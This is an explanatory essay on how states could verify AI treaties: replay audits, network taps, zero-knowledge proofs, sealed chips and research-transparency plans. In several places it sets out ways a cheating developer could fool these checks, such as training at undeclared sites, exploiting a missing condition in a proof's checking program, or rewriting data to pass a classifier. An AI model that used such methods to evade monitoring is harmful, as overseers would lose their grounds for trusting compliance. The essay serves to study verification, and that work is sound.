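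Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. Their argument depends on what training requires, and future methods might require less. The limits also have to suit real customers. An AI agent that works for days, or a model that watches hours of video, takes in far more data than a chat does, and raising the limits narrows the gap between what they allow and what training needs. The prover will also want to update its models, so the parties need rules on when it may replace the frozen copy and where the new weights may come from.

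Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it is mostly inference, and a model's attempts at practice tasks would pass the checks. The limits would have to block the later step of using those attempts to update the weights. If the prover can send the attempts to an undeclared site and train there, checks at the declared site will not detect the training.

The method helps preserve secrecy because the verifier needs to know only that the program is fixed and the tasks are small, not the architecture or the recipe. For the same reason, the method cannot show whether a model is dangerous or what customers use it for.

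### Is permitted training harder to verify?

If an agreement stops all training at monitored sites, the verifier only has to check inference, but an agreement that allows training up to a cap requires checking the training too. AI 2040, a plan by the AI Futures Project, would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later.

Inference is easier to isolate than training. Cankaya thinks the monitored boundary for inference could enclose as few as several hundred chips, with little crossing it except text, instructions and occasional file transfers. For training, the boundary might have to enclose every chip working on the run. Otherwise the taps would have to go on the internal cables, which carry far more data.

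Replaying inference also takes less computation than replaying training. Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ operations over a million steps, or 10²⁰ per step. An audit room with 72 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 23 minutes to repeat one step and 48 days to repeat 3,000 steps. Answering a typical request might take 10¹⁵ operations, which one of those chips could repeat in a second.

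Auditors could save time by repeating only part of a step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The system divides the model's layers into blocks and commits to the values passing between them. The customer later chooses a block and a range of steps, and a sealed part of a chip recalculates only those. The system is meant for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. These companies and their providers have less to fear from each other than rival states do.

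Repeating some steps correctly does not prove that they belong to one genuine run, because a cheat could join pieces of different runs together. Baker and colleagues list further checks that would make this harder, such as whether the intermediate copies of the model improve at the normal rate for training, whether replacing the data or the algorithm has the expected effect, and whether the code is structured like a training program. Unlike repeating a customer's request, such checks put the whole recipe at risk, because the audit room must handle the training data and the algorithm.

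*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs of training, so that regulators would no longer have to rely on developers' own reports.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui cautioned against putting most technical and political effort into checking inference. Lui sees some use in that work and agrees that verifying training is probably harder. But verifying training would let some training continue, whereas inference-only checks would mainly support a coordinated pause.

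Governments may well refuse a complete pause in training. Developers train models for ordinary reasons, such as correcting faults and adding recent information, and a state that is behind would have to accept staying behind. If governments will only sign an agreement that allows some training, inference checks can still cover the sites reserved for running models, but the verifier will have no good way to check other sites. Supporters of starting with inference can reply that a narrower system is more likely to be ready in time, and that auditors could test newly trained models in the meantime. Such tests would catch a model that was too capable, at least if the developer declared it, but would not show how much compute the training took.

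The disagreement is mostly about which treaty governments would accept, and engineering cannot settle it. Inference-only verification is clearly better at protecting algorithmic secrets, because auditors never need to see the training recipe.

### What has been built

Network taps are ordinary commercial products. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record its traffic. Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. But the combined device, which would clean and hash a data centre's traffic while two hostile states watched, exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

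Replay is more developed. Besides the program that imitates Nvidia chips, there is a working service, *EigenAI* (2026), which accepts a model's answers by default and repeats the calculation if somebody disputes one. It fixes the software versions and uses the same type of chip so that the results are identical. It relies on financial penalties to stop operators from cheating, which would do little to deter a government.

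The audit room is still only a proposal, although its parts have precedents, including the information barriers for warheads. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the computers, power them or feed in data without creating a new way for information to leak. The software that would judge compliance is also at an early stage. In one demonstration, an inspector built on Anthropic's Claude tried to distinguish training from inference using measurements such as power and memory use. The parties would need to know how well such an inspector held up against a prover trying to fool it.

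In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the author would be confident that the inference-only system would slow training substantially only if at least one of three measures worked. The verifier could account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, or use replay to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these. Amodo's wipe takes an estimated 43 minutes for one tray of chips, which is much too slow for the second measure.

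More people are now working on these problems. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to check that the centres stayed off.

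## Can cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware hide the algorithm too?

To repeat a calculation, auditors need a machine that holds the prover's weights and code, and both sides must agree on who controls it. A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the proposed warhead comparison, would make that machine unnecessary. The prover does the calculation and hands over a file that anyone can check but that reveals only that the calculation was correct. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs approved code and certifies which code it ran.

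Both methods can protect weights. Protecting the architecture and the training recipe, which are much shorter and easier to copy, is harder.

### Proving one answer

Suppose a developer wants to prove that an approved model gave a certain answer. *TeleSparse* (2025), a paper on such proofs, writes the calculation as

y = f(x; w)

where x is the request, y is the answer, w stands for the weights and f is the architecture. The verifier knows everything except w.

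Imagine a toy model that multiplies each of two inputs by a secret weight and adds the results. A proof would go as follows:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to its two weights, with random digits mixed in.
2. The verifier sends the inputs 2 and 4, and the model answers 26.
3. The prover makes a proof of the statement "I know two numbers, a and b, that match the commitment, and 2a + 4b = 26".
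4. The verifier runs a checking program on the commitment, the inputs, the answer and the proof. If the program accepts, the verifier can be confident that the statement is true, but it does not learn that the weights are 3 and 5.

A real model does billions of multiplications for each token, far too many for the verifier to check one by one. In many systems, as *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains, the prover instead commits to a polynomial, which is a formula like 3t² + 5t + 1 but much longer. The polynomial encodes all the intermediate results, so that "every step is correct" becomes an equation between two polynomials. The verifier can test the equation at a single random value of t, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values. If d is a trillion and the verifier chooses from 10³⁸ values, the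 chance that a false calculation passes is at most

10¹² ÷ 10³⁸ = 10⁻²⁶

Usually the prover computes the random value by hashing its own commitment. The prover cannot know the value until it has fixed the polynomial, so it cannot choose a polynomial that happens to pass.

The answer can still reveal information that the proof keeps hidden. In the toy example, the verifier knows that 2a + 4b = 26, and a second request would usually give it another equation, which would be enough to work out both weights. A language model has far too many weights for that, but a rival can still train its own model on the answers.

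### Most proofs reveal the architecture

To check the toy proof, the verifier had to know that the model multiplies and adds. For a language model, the verifier would need to know the number and sizes of the layers and the operations in each, because these determine the equations it has to test. *TeleSparse* assumes that the verifier knows the architecture, as earlier work did. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that many systems reveal the architecture even when they hide the weights.

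A standard cryptographic proof hides a model's weights but publishes its architecture. Rival AI developers would want almost the opposite, because the architecture is easy to leak and the weights are hard to leak anyway.

Some newer systems hide both. One way is to write a general checking program that reads a private description of the model. The verifier knows the program but not the description, and the proof shows only that the program accepted some description matching the prover's commitment. According to the survey, proofs usually take more computation when they hide the architecture, partly because designers can no longer use shortcuts that fit one structure.

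A larger model also takes more work to prove, so the amount of work tends to reveal the model's approximate size. The prover could disguise the size by adding dummy layers, but padding a 60-layer model to 100 layers would add about two-thirds more work.

The computer that makes the proof can also leak information, because the zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the messages the prover sends. *ZKCache* (2026) studies whether another program on the same computer could learn a model's architecture by observing how the proving software uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. In EZKL, an existing proving tool, two phases of proof generation leave traces in the cache that depend on the model. A state could make its proofs on computers that nobody else uses, but it would also have to keep the verifier's power sensors away from them.

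### A plan for proving a whole training run

Peigné and colleagues apply the general-program approach to pretraining. Their private description, the training specification, lists the model's layers, the number format, the batch size, the way the software shuffles the data and the way the chips communicate. It therefore contains part of the recipe as well as the architecture. The procedure has five steps:

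1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that fixes the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The prover performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the document to a real calculation.
3. During the run, the prover's chips hash the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Network taps hash the data passing between servers.
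4. The verifier picks a step and some random entries from its results. The prover repeats the step on its own chips and gives the values to the public checking program, which confirms that they match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is right.
5. The program adds the step's operations to a running total, and it will not produce a valid proof if the total exceeds the cap.

The verifier never receives the values themselves. The prover can combine the proofs into a single file of about 200 kilobytes.

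Peigné and colleagues suggest checking 4,605 entries from each set of results. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01 per cent were wrong, that chance would be about 63 per cent. The check is therefore good at catching a prover that skipped or replaced a large part of a calculation, but not one that changed a few numbers.

They expect a verifier to learn only the number of layers and the model's rough scale, which they say regulators already require developers to disclose. The public running total may reveal a bit more, because a verifier that saw it after every step could work out how many operations each step took. That number depends on the model's size and how much text it reads per step, so a rival that knew one of these could estimate the other. Publishing the total less often would help.

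Most of this is still a plan. Making the chips' results exactly repeatable slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the hashing would slow training by another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, assuming better software than they have now. From these figures they project a slowdown of 2 to 10 per cent for a model with 405 billion weights, almost 60 times as large. One common way of dividing a model among chips would slow training more until somebody writes new software for it.

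Baker and colleagues had cited an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new projection is much lower because the chips train at nearly normal speed outside the proof, and the prover later proves only a sample of the results. The projection also leaves out the cost of making those proofs, which Peigné and colleagues estimate at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

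They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, but list 13 problems researchers must solve first. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight. They write that nobody has done this for a model with even a million weights. Presumably they mean with the chips' own rounding, because earlier systems have proved single training steps after converting the model to simpler arithmetic. If proving backpropagation turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

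The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models, and nearly all go through reinforcement learning, so the first working version might not cover the training runs that a treaty would most need to check.

### What a proof costs now

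Proofs of inference are much further along. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full proof usually takes 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, or more. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed about 803 seconds of GPU time to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

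In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove complete answers and report running 20 to 60 times as fast as the best earlier systems, though on small models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

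| System | What it proves | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a model with 13 billion weights | About 803 seconds on one GPU |
| DeepProve | Whole answers from the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | About 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| FlashProve | Requests of up to 1,024 tokens to Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU |

Much of FlashProve's speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 17 billion of the model's weights for each token, so the prover can ignore the rest. The developer takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds without a GPU.

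The proof still requires a lot of computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. These figures compare proving a version of Maverick compressed to 4-bit weights to running an 8-bit version on ordinary software. The limit of 1,024 tokens would also exclude most work by AI agents, which can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens.

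It is not yet known whether FlashProve can hide an architecture. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the proof reveals nothing about the weights, but that promise does not cover the architecture. The tests could not have shown whether FlashProve hides an architecture, because they used Maverick, whose architecture and weights Meta has published.

### Proving only a sample

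As with replay, the prover can commit to all its requests and answers, then prove only those that the verifier picks at random. If proving an answer takes 94 times as much computation as producing it, and the verifier picks one request in 10,000, the proofs add less than 1 per cent to the total computation.

If the 3,000 checks in the replay example were proofs of 1,024-token requests, they would take one GPU just under eight hours at FlashProve's speed. At zkLLM's speed, 3,000 proofs would take 28 days, and each would cover only one pass through a much smaller model. With sampling, proofs for large models now take fairly little computing time, provided the requests are short, whereas two years ago they would have been just about practical for small models.

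Anchuri and colleagues go further by sampling within each answer. The prover commits to every intermediate value. The verifier picks one number in the output, checks it against the values that fed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated values would work less well, because in the experiments a substituted model often differed noticeably only in its later layers. Sampling cuts the prover's work from minutes to milliseconds.

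However, the prover has to show the verifier the values along the path, so the method is not zero-knowledge. It also aims to detect only a substantially different model, not every small error. It would suit a customer who wants to know whether a company has swapped in a cheaper model, but not a state hiding its methods from a rival.

### If the checking program is wrong

A proof shows that the prover's numbers satisfy the conditions in the checking program. If the programmer forgot a condition, the prover can make a valid proof of a false statement.

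Suppose the program has to check that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2. It should test that 17 = 5 × quotient + remainder and that the remainder is between 0 and 4. If it tests only the first condition, it will also accept a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 12. A model's calculations involve many roundings of this kind, so a cheat could exploit the missing test repeatedly until the model appeared to give any answer the cheat wanted. The verifier would not notice the out-of-range remainders because the proof hides them.

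FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such mistakes with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They wrote one checking program in Lean and a faster one in an ordinary programming language, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the system now exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean version and the running code) and that the team does not promise they all match. People still have to read the Lean statements and judge whether they mean the same thing as the paper.

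The software that makes the proofs has no such mathematical backing. A mistake in it should not make a sound checking program accept a false answer, but it could expose the prover's secrets, for example if the software uses the same random digits twice. So in practice, verifiers are better protected against mistakes than provers are.

Setting up some proof systems also requires a secret number, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. Two hostile states would have trouble agreeing on who should generate and destroy it. Newer systems can work without the secret number, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes one of them.

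### Running the check in a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment runs ordinary code at close to ordinary speed. It relies on the hardware to keep everyone else out, and even the machine's owner should be unable to see inside. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash. The verifier uses the manufacturer's public key to confirm the signature, then compares the hash with that of the program both sides approved.

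Companies are starting to offer sealed hardware to customers who want their requests to stay private. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes a service where customers send encrypted requests that only the code in the sealed machine can read. Auditors compare the chip's certificate with published fingerprints of the code, and public logs let them check later what ran on a given day. In November, OpenAI said it was testing such a service.

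Two states could use the same arrangement to check an AI model. They would agree on a checking program, and the prover would load its weights, code and records into the sealed chip, which would output only the program's answer. Hiding the architecture requires no additional mathematics, because the program can read it inside the chip. This is an advantage over zero-knowledge proofs, as long as the answer is short and the seal holds.

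*Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a large model does not fit in the memory of one sealed environment, and that fine-tuning it takes even more memory, so the system it describes checks the model in blocks. Sealed main processors are widely available, but the specialised chips that do most AI work support sealing less consistently.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested a sealed evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. An evaluator may want to keep its questions secret so that a developer cannot train on them, while the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret. The partners used public stand-ins for both, a small model called GPT-2 and a set of biology questions. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. The institute would receive the results but not the weights, and Anthropic would not see the questions. The trial showed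 that two organisations could agree on a program and run it this way. It did not involve a model of current size or a participant trying to get around the protections.

Miller also reports that a security researcher planted fake secrets in requests to many AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only sealed machines. Sealed services handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is more than chance would suggest. But the sample is tiny, and a secret can also leak before it reaches the sealed machine or after it leaves.

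### Whose chip would rivals trust?

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Miller names Intel, AMD and Nvidia as the makers of this technology, and all three are American. If a Chinese laboratory had to load its training recipe into one of their chips, it would worry that the chip had a hidden way to copy the recipe out. If it used a Chinese chip, American inspectors would worry that the manufacturer had signed a certificate for a program that never ran. Peigné and colleagues consider this dependence on a few companies a serious weakness for international verification.

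The prover also keeps the machine in its own building and can attack it for as long as it likes. Researchers have extracted signing keys from sealed chips they had physical access to. *Trusting What You Cannot See* excludes attacks on the sealed hardware from its analysis, which is reasonable for a company renting computers but not for a treaty between rivals.

The two states could run every check on chips from both countries, as in Cankaya's audit room, and accept the result only if the chips agreed. But each chip would hold the prover's secrets, and one bad chip could leak them unless the prover physically isolated the chips. Secrecy would then depend more on that isolation than on the seal.

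Governments could also design a chip together and publish the plans. Peigné and colleagues estimate that ordinary verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install, and think a jointly designed one would take longer because governments would have to agree on the design. Even then, each side would need evidence that the factory had followed the plans.

Zero-knowledge proofs largely avoid this problem, since the verifier can check them on its own computer. That is a strong argument for using them between rivals, despite the extra computation they require. But a proof shows only that a calculation was correct, not what the prover's other chips were doing. To connect the proof to real machines, the training plan needs network taps. The plan also offers a cheaper alternative, in which network cards certify their own software, but the verifier would then have to trust the cards'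 manufacturer. Peigné and colleagues want to replace the cards with taps that the verifier owns, because they think a well-resourced adversary could defeat the cards.

### Writing a rule for a method nobody has seen

A cryptographic proof or a chip's certificate applies to one exact program, which somebody has to write. The program is fairly easy to write when the limit is an approved list of models or a cap on compute, because it only has to compare hashes or count operations.

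Rules about methods are much harder to write. Peigné and colleagues suggest that a prover could commit in advance to leaving out a particular phase, such as reinforcement learning, and that the program could check the private specification for it. Suppose a treaty bans training a model on its own solutions to practice problems. A developer could generate the solutions at another site, add them to its dataset and train on them as ordinary text. It could then truthfully prove that it had followed its specification and that the specification contained no reinforcement learning.

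The plan also allows a limit on the share of the data that a public classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags as suspicious. The prover can run the same classifier in private and rewrite its data until they pass.

A forbidden method that only the prover knows is the hardest case. The verifier cannot write a test for a method it doesn't know about, and a prover that wants to keep using the method has a reason to hide it. Negotiators could instead ban every calculation that changes a model's weights by more than an approved procedure allows. The program could test for violations of that rule, and the test would catch new methods as well as old ones. The rule would also stop developers from trying harmless improvements until they had disclosed them to someone who could approve them.

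## Should states protect their algorithms, share them or accept leaks?

A treaty that regulates training methods will eventually require someone to inspect them. Cryptography and sealed chips can limit what inspectors see, but some know-how will probably still leak. Governments could try to build a system that hides nearly all of their know-how, or they could publish most of it so that little is left to steal. They could also sign a treaty and accept the leaks, or decide that no inspection is worth the risk.

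### Building a system that keeps secrets

Harack and colleagues think governments can have a treaty and keep their secrets. They expect that a few years of serious work would let states verify rules about what data centres compute, including how developers train and run models. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even the secret work that armies and intelligence agencies do with AI. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

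Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and rate how well states could verify each. States could already verify a project that pools their resources for a shared goal, because the institution running it would normally show its members what it was doing. They could also share chips or knowledge about AI risks, if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. The rating for rules on data-centre computation changes from "no" today to "yes" after five years of serious effort, while the rating for detailed rules on AI weapons improves only from "very limited" to "limited".

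In the scheme they favour, equipment in the prover's data centre commits the prover to its data and code. The prover reveals these only inside a neutral data centre that both states build, inspect and guard. Programs there check the data and release a verdict, and neither state sees the other's files. The commitments could come from sealed chips or from devices on the network cables. If the states used both, a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

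This arrangement appeals to a leading state because it can sign without giving up its lead. The two sides can also bargain over many details, such as where the neutral centre is, how certain the verifier has to be, and how long after a training run the checks happen. Harack and colleagues argue that with so much to trade, there is probably some combination that both would accept.

But the neutral centre does not exist, and they list how to build one as a subject for further research. It would be a major target for spies because it would handle the code and recipes of both countries' leading developers. A few years is also a long time in AI, so the developments the system is meant to control might happen before it is ready.

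### Publishing the research

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as part of its scenario AI 2040, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit.

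The research done in those centres would be public. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides the information in them among three databases:

- The closed database holds the weights, the values a model calculates while it runs, some training data and some settings. Nobody could read it, including the company's own staff.
- The internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Researchers on the site could read it directly, and anyone else could ask for items from it.
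- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the centre.

Companies would still own and run the centres. Members of the public could rent computing time there and experiment on half-trained models, as the companies' own researchers do. Outgoing data could not exceed about 1 megabyte a second. People would bid for that capacity, and a copy of any data they took out would be free online. In practice, almost every new algorithm would become public immediately.

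The limit on outgoing data is meant to protect the weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, smuggling them out over the network would take decades. At 1 megabyte a second, a trillion weights at one byte each would take less than 12 days. A thief who could disguise them as 1 per cent of the traffic would need about three years. For the theft to take decades, the plan needs a tighter limit or models much larger than a trillion weights.

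The AI Futures Project favors publishing mainly because it worries that governments and companies will make bad decisions if only the developers' staff can see the evidence. It wants outsiders to be able to check a company's argument that its model is safe, and it wants to make it harder for a company or government to train secret loyalties into a model. Openness would also help verification, because a cheat would have to fool everyone who studied the logs, not just a few overworked auditors. Companies would also have less reason to race for a method that their competitors would see at once.

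Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, describes how evaluators have to work without such openness. For a report on risks at AI companies, METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of an AI acting against its developers' intentions, and it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers. Narrow questions like these protected secrets in nuclear and chemical inspections, but they work best when the verifier already knows what to look for.

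The AI Futures Project also considered two more secretive versions. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a guarded boundary and can go home, but reports leave only after both governments approve them. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors must stay inside and cannot communicate with anyone outside. The project guesses that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It calls these guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts.

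The table converts the guesses into gains for a secret project that does no research of its own, on the assumption that the percentages apply to the exponent. If algorithms improve 36-fold over two years and 67 per cent of the improvement leaks, the secret project's algorithms improve about 11-fold (36^0.67).

| Version | Share that leaks | Secret project's gain in two years if algorithms improve sixfold a year | The same if they improve twofold a year |
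|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 67% | 11 times | 2.5 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

On these figures, a secret project gains less from full openness with slow research than from filtered reports with fast research. This supports the plan's main protection against leaks, which is for developers to discover fewer new algorithms. Under Plan A, models would improve mainly because developers used more compute.

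### What the leader gives up

The METR staff member likes the idea of full openness but does not expect it. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects a more limited arrangement based on outside audits. The AI Futures Project agrees that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose its plan.

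Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, sees losing the lead as part of the plan's purpose. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says other companies and countries should catch up so that a few executives or one president cannot control the most capable AI. His team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

China might welcome a chance to catch up, but the forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to do so. The essay puts the American lead at about eight months, and a confident, rising power might see no need for such an agreement to close a gap of that size. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The essay also criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes.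 In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is too dangerous, the two presidents argue about it by phone.

Published methods would also reach countries outside the agreement and any member that meant to cheat. The project replies that methods are of little use without chips. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

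This reply depends on advanced AI still needing a lot of compute. In the discussion of the plan's release, one commenter expected researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter proposed letting only researchers with security clearance learn advanced methods, and stationing Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the efficient method, and each could use it without telling the other. Limited sharing would keep the method from outsiders but give it to the two states best able to exploit it.

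States also cannot take back a published method if the agreement fails. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the AI 2040 project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo wants the two states to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. That would remove the extra chips, but everyone would still know the methods.

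Other critics worry more about the chips. *Additional research for Plan A* describes Tom Davidson's objection that the plan builds up "dry tinder", compute that governments could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the rules broke down. It suggests a version that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce. That version would probably also need less openness, since inspectors could do more of their work by counting chips.

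### Signing despite the leaks

MIRI proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop almost all large-scale training. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban starts at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws, and would have blocked DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

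The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore enter the monitored range without a registered data centre, but would struggle to reach the banned range before better chips or algorithms made the limits out of date.

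The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken these limits. It would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. A way to train large models on scattered home computers would plausibly make verification harder. The draft relies on legal bans backed by several kinds of verification.

Of all the limits in the draft, this one most directly concerns know-how, because inspectors have to judge a job's purpose as well as its size. A researcher could break the ban by working out an idea on a whiteboard or by running an experiment too small for a power meter to detect. The inspectors would need to understand the research well enough to recognise a violation, and people with that knowledge are also the best able to use what they see.

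Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification may leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They accept both because they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They believe that developers are not on course to make such systems safe and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

A government that followed this reasoning would accept leaks if

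(p_race − p_treaty) × L > c

where p_race and p_treaty are the chances of catastrophe with a race and with a treaty, L is the loss from a catastrophe and c is the cost of the leaks. Suppose it considers a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as losing its secrets, so L is 1,000 and c is 1. If the treaty would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 5, the left-hand side is 50 and the government should sign. If the treaty would reduce the risk by only 0.05 of a percentage point, the left-hand side is 0.5 and it should keep its secrets. The decision depends mostly on how dangerous the government thinks AI is, and better inspection equipment would not change that.

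The draft also makes leaks less damaging. A state that learned a rival's recipe could not lawfully use it in a large training run, and further work on it might break the research ban. The recipe would still help a state that cheated, and either state could use it if the treaty collapsed.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Restrictions on research also have a drawback that limits on chips do not. Kokotajlo is open to stopping researchers from sharing certain ideas with one another, but thinks this would probably make the public worse at judging the risks of AI.

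### The case against inspections

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all of these arrangements. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that neither computing time nor weights nor engineering talent is suitable for inspections or ceilings. (A note at the end says that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

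They also expect a treaty to bind American companies more than Chinese ones, because American courts would make American companies comply, while China's government could let its companies cheat. They would prefer that the United States deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as it can.

Their argument is strong against rules on how people use AI, but weaker against a cap on chips, because inspectors can count chips whatever they are being used for. Their alternative also depends on knowing where chips go. They describe how poorly export controls track chips now, citing a case in which Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would be a problem for a treaty too, but inspectors with access to Chinese data centres could find chips that American customs officers cannot. The uneven enforcement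 they describe is a serious danger if verification is poor, but good verification would greatly reduce it.

Daley gives a more careful reason for doubt, arguing that attempts to fix one problem with inspections can make another worse. A state that fears spying limits the data it hands over, so the verifier remains unsure whether that state is complying. Treaty opponents in the verifier's country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, since it can extract more secrets as well as detect more cheating.

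The standard of proof is also partly political. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear test-ban talks, in which opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters assumed it would be hard. Opponents and supporters of an AI treaty could argue in the same way about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

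Daley's essay suggests that the two countries start by warning each other about large training runs, which is less demanding than a cap. It also recommends that they test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, measure what the equipment detects and what it leaks, and publish the uncertainties where they can.

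The Group of Scientific Experts offers a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. An AI version would have to work much faster. Daley expects joint tests to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it, and cautions that a state hoping for a lasting monopoly may not want even a warning agreement.

Negotiators could also settle for weaker inspections. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that riskier weapons often come under stricter oversight, but it suggests that rules based on AI capabilities are most feasible with less intrusive checks. Such checks would protect more secrets. They would suit a warning agreement better than a ban, though, because a state relying on a ban needs more certainty that its rival has stopped.

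### Asking the people who know

People can also reveal cheating. Staff can report violations, inspectors can interview researchers, and intelligence agencies can recruit sources. Harack and colleagues think states could set up these checks comparatively quickly because none of them needs new equipment. They see value in using them alongside technical checks, but would not make a treaty depend on them, because people can be unreliable and create their own security problems. MIRI's draft also relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help find hidden chips.

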